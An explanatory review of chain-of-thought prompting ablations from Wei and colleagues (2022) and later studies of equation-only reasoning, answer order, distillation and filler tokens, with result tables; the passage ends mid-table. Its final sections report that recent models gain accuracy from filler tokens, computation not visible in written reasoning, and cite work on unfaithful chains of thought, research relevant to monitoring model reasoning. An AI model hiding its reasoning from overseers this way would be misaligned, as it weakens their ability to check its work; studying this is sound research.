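# Equation-only, dots and answer-first ablations of chain-of-thought prompting

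## The 2022 experiment and its results

Chain-of-thought prompting is a technique for getting large language models to solve problems that take several steps. The user puts a few problems with step-by-step solutions in the prompt, and the model imitates them by writing intermediate steps (the chain of thought) before answering a new problem. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that this works on large models with no further training. With eight worked examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, more than doubled its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of multi-step grade-school word problems.

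To find out why the technique helps, Wei and colleagues ran an ablation study, which removes or alters one part of a method to see what that part contributes. One prompt replaced the written reasoning with a bare equation, another replaced it with a row of dots, and a third moved the reasoning to after the answer. None of them came close to the performance of full chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K. The researchers concluded that intermediate steps in natural language help in a way that extra tokens alone do not. The paper covers the study in three short paragraphs and a bar chart, with fuller tables in an appendix.

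### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. LaMDA, the Google model used for most of the ablation results, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. To produce the next token, the model runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, a process called a forward pass. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In this experiment, the model always added the most probable token to the text and ran again.

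A model that must answer at once has a single forward pass, through a fixed number of layers, to get from the question to the first token of its answer, whether the problem takes one step or six. If it writes forty tokens first, it gets forty more passes and can also use whatever those tokens record. Because the model generates text from left to right, each token depends only on what comes before it, so reasoning written after the answer cannot change that answer.

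Exemplars are the worked problems in a prompt. Wei and Zhou (2022), in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, describe standard prompting as a series of questions with bare answers, followed by a new question. The model follows the format and gives a bare answer too. Chain-of-thought prompting changes only what the exemplars contain.

### One exemplar in five forms

Wei and colleagues illustrate the method with the problem of how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 more cans of 3 balls each. The table gives the answer part of that exemplar in each of the five forms, with the wording of the reasoning slightly shortened.

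| Form | Answer part of the exemplar |
|---|---|
| Standard prompting | The answer is 11. |
| Chain of thought | Roger started with 5 balls. 2 cans of 3 balls each is 6 balls. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| Equation only (reconstruction) | 5 + 2 * 3 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| Variable compute only (reconstruction) | .............. The answer is 11. |
| Answer first (reconstruction) | The answer is 11. Roger started with 5 balls. 2 cans of 3 balls each is 6 balls. 5 + 6 = 11. |

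The paper prints only the standard and chain-of-thought forms. The other three are reconstructions from its descriptions. The equation form also draws on a sample of LaMDA's output, in which the model writes one equation with its result and then the usual answer sentence. The paper uses as many dots as there are characters in the equation that solves the problem, which is fourteen here with spaces or eight without. The row of dots may be fewer tokens, because tokenizers often merge repeated characters.

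The problem about Roger's tennis balls is only an illustration. The prompts that produced the scores used eight other problems of the same kind, about trees in a grove, cars in a parking lot, bagels and so on. Wei and colleagues wrote the reasoning for these by hand, without tuning it, and used the same eight problems for every benchmark in the table below.

### The results

Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with standard prompting. The ablations therefore used the largest models, mainly the 137-billion-parameter version of LaMDA.

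The experiment's scores are the percentages of questions answered correctly in four sets of word problems. GSM8K (1,319 test questions) is the hardest. In one of its problems, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that raise its value by 150%, and the model must find his profit. ASDiv (2,096 questions) has many one-step problems, such as finding how many balls Ellen has if she has six more than Marin, who has nine. SVAMP (1,000 questions) varies the structure of simple problems. MAWPS combines four smaller sets, three of them easy.

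| Prompt (LaMDA 137B) | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.5 ±0.4 | 29.5 ±0.6 | 40.1 ±0.6 | 43.2 ±0.9 |
| Chain of thought | 14.3 ±0.4 | 36.7 ±0.4 | 46.6 ±0.7 | 57.9 ±1.5 |
| Equation only | 5.4 ±0.2 | 35.1 ±0.4 | 45.9 ±0.6 | 50.1 ±1.0 |
| Variable compute only (dots) | 6.4 ±0.3 | 28.0 ±0.6 | 39.4 ±0.4 | 41.3 ±1.1 |
| Answer first | 6.1 ±0.4 | 30.7 ±0.9 | 38.6 ±0.6 | 43.6 ±1.0 |

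The equation-only ablation tested whether a chain of thought helps with word problems mainly because it contains the equations that solve them. When the model wrote only the equation, it did nearly as well on ASDiv as with a full chain of thought, and on SVAMP it kept more than three quarters of the gain over standard prompting. On GSM8K it scored slightly below standard prompting. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that the model can easily translate a one-step or two-step question into an equation, but GSM8K questions are too involved for it to translate without reasoning in words first.

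The dots ablation tests a different explanation, that the gain comes from extra computation in proportion to difficulty. A longer output means more forward passes, and harder problems tend to draw longer chains of thought, so the content of the tokens might not matter. Replacing the chain of thought with dots keeps the extra passes but removes the content. If this explanation were right, the dots should have raised accuracy above the baseline, but accuracy was 6.4 against a baseline of 6.5 on GSM8K and slightly below the baseline on the other three benchmarks. Wei and colleagues inferred that variable computation by itself does not explain the method's success. They added that there appears to be some use in expressing the steps in natural language.

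The dots result does not show that natural language in particular helps. Dots would fail just as badly if any informative notation worked, and on ASDiv a bare equation did almost as well as sentences. The evidence for natural language comes from the equation-only score on GSM8K. Even the narrower inference about computation applies only to a small amount of it, because the equations and the rows of dots were short.

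The answer-first prompt tests whether worked reasoning in the exemplars helps simply by activating relevant knowledge from the model's training. If so, moving the reasoning after the answer should make little difference, because the model still reads the same sentences before it reaches the new question. The model loses only the chance to reason before answering. Scores with this prompt stayed within 1.5 points of standard prompting on every benchmark, higher on two and lower on two. Wei and colleagues took this to mean that working through the steps in sequence is useful for reasons beyond activating knowledge. They later tried the answer-first prompt on commonsense and symbolic tasks, with broadly similar results.

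They also read 50 of LaMDA's chains of thought from GSM8K problems it had answered correctly, and found the logic and arithmetic sound in all but two. This is consistent with the model using what it writes, but it is weaker evidence than the answer-first comparison, because sound reasoning and a right answer could occur together without one producing the other.

Wei and colleagues also ran the same ablations on GSM8K with PaLM 540B, but they published those results only in a bar chart, without the underlying numbers. Any precise account of the experiment therefore has to rely on the LaMDA results.

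### The first version, January 2022

Wei and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 28 January 2022, before they had results for PaLM. Its main ablation table covers GSM8K and MultiArith, the two benchmarks on which chain of thought had helped most. MultiArith contains 600 multi-step problems, simpler than those in GSM8K. In one, a cafeteria orders 42 red apples and 7 green ones, 9 students want fruit, and the model must find how many apples are left over.

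| Prompt (LaMDA 137B) | MultiArith, first version | GSM8K, first version | GSM8K, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.6 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Chain of thought | 45.0 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| Equation only | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Variable compute only (dots) | 7.7 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Answer first | 7.6 | 5.9 | 6.1 |

MultiArith shows by far the clearest contrast in either version of the paper. Chain of thought added 37 points there, and no altered prompt added more than 0.1. The final version doesn't show this result because its ablation table reports only a combined score for MAWPS, which consists of MultiArith and three easier sets. Combining the scores is also why the equation-only prompt appears to get about half of the benefit on MAWPS. In the January figures, that prompt beat the full chain of thought by 1.5 to 3.8 points on the three easy sets but scored only 5.7 on MultiArith.

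The GSM8K scores changed by up to half a point between versions of the paper. Wei and colleagues list the models and benchmarks they added but do not explain these changes, which are about as large as the differences between the scores for standard prompting, dots and answer first.

The final version also drops a qualification from the January conclusion, where they wrote that natural language appeared to have meaningful utility "at least in this particular setup". They had more evidence by then, having tried the dots on PaLM and on commonsense and symbolic tasks. But every test still used exemplars to elicit the dots, in models that weren't specially trained to use them, so the qualification would have been just as accurate in the final version.

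### How precise the figures are

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, though they are easy to misread as margins of error. The order of exemplars in a prompt can affect a model's answers, so Wei and colleagues ran each LaMDA test five times, with the eight exemplars in a different random order each time, and reported the average score with its standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.4 points means that reordering the exemplars made little difference. All five runs used the same 1,319 questions, so the standard deviation does not measure how the score would change with a different set of similar questions.

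That second uncertainty is sampling error. For a true accuracy *p* and *n* questions, the standard error of the measured score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,319 questions, it is about 0.7 percentage points at an accuracy of 6.5% and about 1 point at 14.3%. Only testing more questions would reduce this error; averaging over more exemplar orders would not.

Chain of thought beat standard prompting on GSM8K by 7.8 points, or roughly 103 more correct answers. The difference is more than six times its standard error, so by this measure the main result is secure. If anything, the scoring rule lowered the chain-of-thought score, because in the first version Wei and colleagues counted any output without the phrase "The answer is" as wrong, and only about 80% of LaMDA's chain-of-thought outputs on GSM8K followed that format.

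The comparison between dots and standard prompting is less decisive. The scores differ by a tenth of a point, or about one question. If they came from independent samples, the 95% interval around that difference would extend nearly two points in each direction. The true interval is probably narrower because both prompts were tested on the same questions, but how much narrower depends on how many questions switched between right and wrong, which the paper does not report. The experiment could easily have missed a real one-point gain from the dots, or about 13 more correct answers. That gain would be small compared with the effect of chain of thought, but it would raise the baseline score by about 15%. The experiment therefore rules out dots as an explanation for most of the benefit in LaMDA, but the dots may still have a small effect.

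The other benchmarks show no sign of a benefit from the dots, which scored 1.5 points below the baseline on SVAMP, 0.7 below on ASDiv and 1.9 below on MAWPS. Each deficit is within sampling error, but a consistent benefit would probably have raised at least one of these scores above the baseline.

Neither kind of error covers the choice of wording. When Wei and colleagues had co-authors rewrite the reasoning in the exemplars, LaMDA's chain-of-thought score on GSM8K ranged from 11.1, for a deliberately terse style, to 17.6, a far wider range than reordering the exemplars produced. They ran this check only on the full chain of thought. The equation-only, dots and answer-first prompts each had a single design, so we don't know how much a different design would have changed their scores.

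## Equations without words, and reasoning after the answer

How much of the chain-of-thought gain over standard prompting a bare equation recovered depended heavily on the benchmark: 78% on SVAMP, 89% on ASDiv, 47% on MAWPS and nothing on GSM8K. (The SVAMP share depends on the table. Another one in the paper puts the full chain of thought at 37.5 instead of 36.7, which would lower the share to 70%.)

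Of these four benchmarks, only GSM8K showed no benefit from the equation, so the argument that models need natural language depends on why the equation failed there.

### The ping-pong problem

Wei and colleagues illustrate the failure with a problem that LaMDA solved with chain-of-thought prompting but not with equation-only prompting. Mike plays ping pong for 40 minutes. He scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20, and the model must find his total score. The correct working is 4 + 4 × 1.25 = 9. With the equation-only prompt, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it restated the facts, calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5 for the second 20 minutes and reached 9.

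Wei and colleagues attribute the error to the difficulty of translating the question into an equation. The equation does mistranslate the question, taking 25% of the 20 minutes instead of 25% of the 4 points. But LaMDA also made an arithmetic mistake, which they don't mention. It evaluated 4 + 20 × 0.25 as 6, when the value is 9. Since 9 happens to be the correct answer to the question, LaMDA got it wrong because of the miscalculation.

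The example doesn't isolate the difficulty of translation, because a single equation also forces the model to do all the arithmetic in the forward pass that produces the number after the equals sign. A chain of thought spreads the arithmetic over several steps. Using a calculator to evaluate the equations could separate the two difficulties. If the equation-only score stayed near 5% even with perfect arithmetic, translation would be the main obstacle. Wei and colleagues applied a Python calculator to the equations in LaMDA's full chains of thought, which raised the GSM8K score from 14.3 to 17.8, but they list no such score for the equation-only prompt.

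### Separating words from steps

The equation-only prompt removes both the words and the division into steps. In the tennis-ball exemplar, the chain of thought first calculates that two cans hold 6 balls and then adds 5. The single equation, 5 + 2 * 3 = 11, omits the intermediate result, 6. A prompt could drop the words and keep the steps (2 * 3 = 6, then 5 + 6 = 11), but the 2022 study has no such variant.

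In *Text and Patterns*, an early and more detailed follow-up, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) divided the exemplars' reasoning into symbols (the numbers, in a maths problem), patterns (the equations) and text (everything else), and altered one at a time. Their main model was the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM.

| Reasoning in the exemplars | GSM8K accuracy (PaLM 62B) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.11 |
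| Full chain of thought | 27.37 |
| Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.70 |
| Wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.39 |
| Sentences in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* | 23.22 |
| Text without equations | 21.46 |
| People and objects that don't match the question | 16.60 |
| One equation without text | 10.01 |

A single equation again gave no benefit, which confirms the LaMDA result on a second model. Text without equations kept about two thirds of the gain. This comparison is uneven because the text still states the intermediate result (two toys each from mom and dad is 4 more toys), while the equation, 5 + (2 * 2) = 9, skips it, so it doesn't establish that words matter more than equations.

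Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also give examples that support the translation explanation better than the ping-pong problem does. One question asks how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds in a pet store have in total. With the equation-only prompt, the model wrote 5 + 2 + 10 = 17. With a full chain of thought, it first stated how many legs each kind of animal has and then reached 48. Another question says a crocodile grows 8 inches in 4 years and asks how much it grows in 13 years. The model wrote 8 * 13 = 104 instead of finding the yearly rate and reaching 26. In both cases the model solved the wrong equation correctly. The examples were drawn from problems that only the full chain of thought solved, so they show that such errors happen but not how often.

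Rai and Yao (2024), in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, come closer to separating the effect of the words from the effect of the steps. They removed all the words from the exemplars but kept one equation per step, as in "32 + 42 = 74. 74 - 35 = 39." Llama2-7B, a small open model from Meta, scored 13.41 on GSM8K with these exemplars, against 16.83 with the full chain of thought. It scored 12.58 with exemplars that kept the words and intermediate results but not the equations. The loss from removing the words is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. The difference between 13.41 and 12.58 is well within sampling error.

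The stepwise equations thus kept about 80% of the full chain's accuracy, whereas a single equation did no better than answering directly on LaMDA. The models are different, and Rai and Yao report no score for direct answers, so we can't calculate how much of the gain over direct answering the stepwise equations kept. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the single equation's loss came from leaving out the intermediate steps.

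Rai and Yao's explanation is that words activate useful parts of the network. They identified neurons associated with arithmetic and with connecting words such as "therefore", and counted how often these were among the most active while the model read the exemplars. Removing the words cut the count from 1,119 to 783. But it also shortened the prompt, which alone gives neurons fewer chances to be active. The count is also a poor guide to whether a prompt works, because another of their prompts, which replaced the results of calculations with names, kept the count at 1,087 while accuracy fell to 7.58.

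### Numbers-only reasoning in models of 2024

Later models need the words much less. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) compared 31 instructions for shortening a model's reasoning, including "Only use numbers or equations." The default instruction was to think step by step. They gave instructions instead of exemplars and tested each model on 500 problems per benchmark. The table shows the results for GSM8K and for the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark.

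| Model | GSM8K: no reasoning | GSM8K: default | GSM8K: numbers only | MMLU-Pro Math: no reasoning | MMLU-Pro Math: default | MMLU-Pro Math: numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 92.8 | 97.4 | 41.8 | 80.8 | 79.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.0 | 94.6 | 92.0 | 32.4 | 75.0 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.8 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 48.2 | 80.8 | 76.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.6 | 95.2 | 93.0 | 30.2 | 68.8 | 63.2 |
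| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.6 | 96.2 | 89.6 | 42.6 | 74.4 | 63.4 |

On GSM8K, GPT-4o did better with numbers only than with its default reasoning, and used 76 tokens on average instead of 266. Five other restricted formats, including bullet points and text without spaces, also beat the default for GPT-4o. Something about the default prompt therefore seems to have hurt the model's performance, so the result doesn't mean that numbers are better than words.

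The harder benchmark is more informative because its scores are further from the ceiling. Every model scored lower on it without words, with losses ranging from about 1 point for GPT-4o to 11 for Llama. The numbers-only instruction still preserved between 65% and 96% of the gain over answering immediately. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 74.8 to 63.8, but Llama rose slightly, from 55.4 to 57.0. Words seem to help with some hard problems, but how much depends on the model and the benchmark.

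These results don't contradict the 2022 finding, because the instruction allowed any number of equations. An average of 76 tokens leaves room for several steps, so Lee and colleagues removed the words without removing the steps. The models also didn't always follow the instructions. Llama's "no reasoning" answers on GSM8K averaged 98 tokens, more than its numbers-only answers, so it must often have reasoned anyway. Some words probably remained in the numbers-only condition too. Default scores on GSM8K are also above 92%, so the benchmark can no longer show much about what these models gain from words.

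Lee and colleagues argue that the length of the reasoning matters more than its form. For each question, they looked for a threshold number of tokens above which the model answered correctly, whatever the format, and below which it failed. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, these thresholds correctly classified 97% of answers as right or wrong. That figure is somewhat inflated because they fitted each threshold to the same answers they then classified. If they are right, LaMDA's single equation may have failed on GSM8K partly because it was too short to hold the necessary steps. They limit the claim to reasonably informative text and expect blank space to do worse.

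The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Wei and colleagues drew. For LaMDA and PaLM, one equation could not replace a chain of thought on multi-step problems. In later models, a series of equations provides most of the benefit of a chain of thought, so natural language helps but is not essential.

### Reasoning after the answer

Wei and colleagues used the answer-first prompt to test whether the exemplars help merely by activating knowledge from training. The prompt keeps the words and the steps but moves them after the answer, and it gave almost no benefit on the arithmetic benchmarks.

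A model may also gain access to such knowledge by writing, not only by reading exemplars. One of Wei and colleagues' problems is whether a pear would sink in water, and the chain of thought begins with the density of a pear, about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than that of water. Once the density is in the text, the model can use it to answer. The answer-first prompt removes both this help and the chance to reason in sequence, so we can't tell from its failure which of the two the model needed.

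The results on other kinds of task help to some extent. All are for LaMDA except those for SayCan, which come from PaLM.

| Task | Standard | Chain of thought | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date understanding | 21.5 ±0.6 | 26.8 ±2.1 | 20.9 ±1.0 |
| Sports understanding | 59.5 ±3.0 | 85.8 ±1.8 | 63.0 ±2.0 |
| SayCan (robot planning) | 80.8 ±1.8 | 91.7 ±1.4 | 83.3 ±0.6 |
| Last-letter concatenation | 5.8 ±0.6 | 77.5 ±3.8 | 0.0 ±0.0 |
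| Coin flip | 49.0 ±2.1 | 99.6 ±0.3 | 50.2 ±0.5 |

In the sports task, the model judges whether a sentence is plausible, such as one in which João Moutinho catches a screen pass in the NFC championship. It has to recall that Moutinho plays soccer and that the championship belongs to American football, and compare the two. Chain of thought added 26 points, while the answer-first prompt added only 3.5. The task involves little reasoning beyond recalling two facts, so the result fits the idea that the gain comes from writing those facts down before answering. It counts against the knowledge explanation only in the version where the exemplars alone activate the knowledge.

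Coin flip is a much cleaner test. Each question describes a coin that starts heads up and lists who flips it and who doesn't, and the model must answer whether it is still heads up. Chain of thought raised LaMDA's accuracy from chance to almost perfect, and moving the reasoning after the answer returned it to chance. Better recall can't explain the gain, because the question contains all the information needed to answer it.

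Last-letter concatenation requires the model to recall spelling and follow a sequence of steps. It joins the last letters of a person's names, so "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". Oddly, the answer-first exemplars lowered LaMDA's score from 5.8 to 0.0, with no correct answers in any of the five exemplar orders. This may reflect a systematic change in what the model wrote, perhaps in the format of its answers, rather than a small loss of ability, but this is a guess.

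The date and SayCan results add little evidence. Chain of thought itself gained only about 5 points on dates, and the answer-first prompt's advantage on SayCan amounts to three of the 120 test examples.

### The order of steps within the reasoning

Order also matters inside a chain of thought that comes before the answer. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, shuffled parts of the exemplars' reasoning and tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems. The model scored 48.5 with the original reasoning and 15.4 with standard prompting. Shuffling only the numbers and equations lowered the score to 35.8, and shuffling only the sentences lowered it to 25.8. One shuffled exemplar mentions the chocolates two sisters had left after eating, and only then gives the number they had originally.

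Wang and colleagues read 20 of the outputs that followed exemplars with shuffled sentences and found that 14 copied the disorder. The shuffled exemplars thus lowered scores by changing what the model wrote before its answer. By contrast, exemplars with invalid reasoning in a sensible order still scored 39.5, and the model usually reasoned soundly despite their faults. A later version, text-davinci-003, was less sensitive to shuffling, with its score falling from 54.5 to 50.4 when numbers were shuffled and to 41.9 when sentences were.

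A stated answer can also override correct reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models GSM8K solutions with correct steps but a wrong final line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time. The rate was 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Garcia didn't test answer-first prompts, but the result suggests that a small model's reasoning may not independently check an answer it has already written. Garcia also found that when the models wrote their own reasoning, they settled on the final answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. With an answer-first prompt, models would therefore usually have to answer before they had reached an answer through reasoning.

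### Answer order in training

In training, putting the reasoning after the answer can work better than putting it before. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace's *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, received each question with its correct answer and wrote a rationale for that answer. The students then trained on answers alone, rationales followed by answers, or answers followed by rationales.

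On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of everyday knowledge, GPT-2 scored 63.1 after training on answers alone, 67.2 with the rationale before the answer and 70.9 with the rationale after it. The three conditions ranked in the same order for all three students (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) on all three commonsense benchmarks. The students trained on answer-first text didn't have to write a rationale at test time, because they gave the answer first.

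Rationales placed after the answer didn't have to make sense either. When Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words in these rationales, GPT-2 still scored 69.6 on CommonsenseQA. When they shuffled rationales placed before the answer, the score fell to 34.6, far below the score from training on answers alone. A student model that writes its rationale first has to base its answer on the scrambled text it generates, whereas scrambled text after the answer affects only what the student learns during training. A few well-chosen words from each rationale were enough for the full benefit.

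Wadhwa and colleagues' result is compatible with the failure of answer-first prompting because training changes a model's weights and prompting doesn't. A student trained on thousands of examples can learn which ideas go with which answers and later use this in a single forward pass. Eight exemplars in a prompt give LaMDA little opportunity to do that. The tasks also differ, since questions about everyday knowledge rarely require a sequence of calculations. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't test multi-step arithmetic, so their result is weak evidence about whether a student could learn to solve GSM8K problems without writing the steps.

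Training can also improve a model's answers while making the rationale that precedes them worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's explanations of medical exam questions. Its accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, but the share of its written steps that contained factual errors, as judged by another model, rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. A clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps without knowing their source also found more errors after training. When Jiang and colleagues took a majority vote over 64 answers per question, most of the newly correct answers were options the model had ranked second before training. The effect didn't carry over to non-medical benchmarks such as GSM8K, where the steps constrain the answer more tightly.

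Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, expect the opposite of what Wadhwa and colleagues found. They want to let users read a model's reasoning without letting competitors train on it. Their method moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the steps that support it and deletes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait". People can still follow the result, but a student model has to learn to produce each conclusion before the steps that support it. Student models trained on the rewritten text did worse. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 46.9 instead of 54.2 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and its average over four benchmarks fell by about 6 points.

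The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Ding and colleagues' student models still write out long reasoning at test time and depend on it for their final answers, so a premature conclusion can lead to a wrong answer. Wadhwa and colleagues' student models give their answer first, so it doesn't depend on the reasoning that follows. The 2025 results also don't show how much of the harm came from the new order, because the rewritten text lacked the self-talk too. Measuring the effect of order alone would require training students on reordered text that keeps every "Hmm" and "Wait".

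## Whether filler tokens raise accuracy

Filler tokens are tokens between a question and its answer that carry no information about the problem, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100. The dots in the 2022 experiment left accuracy at the baseline, but the experiment's design made any other result unlikely.

### How little computation the dots added

The chain of thought for the tennis-ball problem has 24 words, numbers and punctuation marks, so writing it gives a model roughly 24 forward passes before the answer. The matching row of 14 dots gives at most 14 passes, and only five if the tokenizer merges dots in threes. The gap probably widens on harder problems, because each extra step adds a sentence to a chain of thought but only a few characters to an equation. The dots therefore gave the model less computation than the chain of thought whose benefit they were meant to explain.

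The model also had to write the dots itself. In the exemplars, the number of dots depended on the length of the equation, so on a new problem the model had to guess the length of an equation it hadn't written. If it copied a typical row of dots from the exemplars, hard problems got no more computation than easy ones. Wei and colleagues don't report how many dots the model wrote. In most later tests, the experimenter avoids this problem by supplying the filler in the prompt.

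### Tests on models of 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model questions from eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. They then replaced the reasoning with strings of dots, ranging from no dots to the token length of the longest of the 100 chains. Accuracy didn't rise on any task. It fell slightly with longer strings on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training.

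This negative result is better than the one from 2022, but on most of the tasks tested, written reasoning itself made little difference to accuracy. It raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and changed it by between −4.7 and +4.4 points on the other seven tasks. Even a filler that recovered half the benefit would have been hard to detect on those seven, so the evidence against filler in this model comes mainly from AQuA.

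GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 also showed no benefit in further tests that year that had the models write the alphabet or count before answering. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 often got the filler itself wrong, for instance by skipping a number when counting to 20. Only GPT-4 improved, gaining about 10 points on GSM8K with two different prompt formats, but it gained nothing on number sequences and showed no clear gain on addition or greatest common divisors. Later tests of GPT-4 on other maths problems also found no gain.

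### Gains on competition problems and arithmetic

In December 2025, Greenblatt reported clear accuracy gains from filler tokens in several models (*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*). Greenblatt tested 17 models on two sets of problems. One contains 907 fairly easy competition problems, about two thirds of them from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school contest. A typical question asks how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The other set contains computer-generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations on integers between −99 and 99.

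In each prompt, Greenblatt told the model to give only the number, with no words or reasoning, and included ten solved problems in the same format. In the filler condition, he also told the model that a count would follow the problem "to give you extra space to process the problem before answering". For Claude models, he started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to continue with its answer. The other models didn't allow this, so he ended their prompts with the same word.

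Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 45.2% to 51.0% with a count to 300 as filler. Greenblatt used a paired t-test, which compares the two conditions problem by problem, because a model tends to get the same problems right with and without filler. The test gives a p-value of about 4 in 10 million, which corresponds to a gain of roughly five standard errors. A test that treated the conditions as independent samples would put the gain at about 2.5 standard errors, which is suggestive.

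The kind of filler made little difference to Opus 4.5's accuracy, which was 50% with repeated dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum (dummy Latin text). The gain didn't come from telling the model about the filler. Accuracy was 50.4% when Greenblatt removed the explanation of the filler from the prompt, and 51.1% when he called the numbers "distractor tokens". When he promised filler but didn't supply any, accuracy was 45.8%, close to the baseline.

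With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems. Filler added 5.8 percentage points, about 13% of the 45.4 points that reasoning added. Allowing for sampling error in the filler gain, the share is between about 8% and 18%. Although the two conditions differ greatly in length, more filler wouldn't have closed the gap, since accuracy was 51.5% when the filler was a count to 1,000 and 50.2% when it was a count to 3,000.

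Greenblatt also tried repeating the question. Like filler, this adds forward passes without letting the model write any reasoning, but a repeated question also carries information about the problem. The table shows nine of the models. For competition problems, the filler was a count to 300 and the repeated question appeared five times; for arithmetic, the count went to 100 and the question appeared ten times.

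| Model | Competition: baseline | Competition: filler | Competition: repeats | Arithmetic: baseline | Arithmetic: filler | Arithmetic: repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
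| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

(Gemini 3 Pro's competition baseline was 47.1 in the run for repeats, which makes that gain 6.6 points.)

Many models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's small Haiku models, stayed near their baselines when given filler. The small competition gains of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3 just pass the usual significance threshold, but with 34 filler comparisons, one or two would pass it by chance. Greenblatt chose the amounts of filler based on trials with Claude models, so other models might have done better with different amounts.

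Repeating the problem helped more models than adding filler tokens did. With repeats, GPT-5.2 gained 8 points on arithmetic, where filler barely helped it, and Qwen3 235B gained 4 points on competition problems. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to benefit from repeats, rising from 19.2% to 21.9%. Greenblatt has no filler results for that model, so it is less certain when filler began to help.

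In the most unusual result, filler cut Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%. But filler raised the model's score on competition problems by 7 points, and repeating the problem raised its arithmetic score by 15. The counting numbers used as filler may have interfered with the numbers in the expression, but this is only a guess, since Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost 14 points under the same conditions. The effect of filler on one task does not reliably predict its effect on another, even within one model.

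Both datasets involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt can't rule out that filler helps only with arithmetic. Even when people find a problem hard for other reasons, a model may fail it because of a calculation it has to do without writing out the steps. A benefit limited to arithmetic would still be relevant to the 2022 experiment, which relied mainly on arithmetic word problems. Filler didn't raise accuracy for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which suggests that Wei and colleagues were right about the models of their time and that only later models could benefit from it.

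### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) repeated the arithmetic test with new problems of the same type and added four-digit multiplication. Each model received ten examples and 1,000 problems per task. With a count to 100 as filler, Opus 4.5's arithmetic accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.0%, a gain of 11.2 points, compared with 11.9 in Greenblatt's test. The result therefore holds on new problems, although the two tests share much of their design.

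| Model | Arithmetic: baseline | Arithmetic: count to 100 | Multiplication: baseline | Multiplication: count to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
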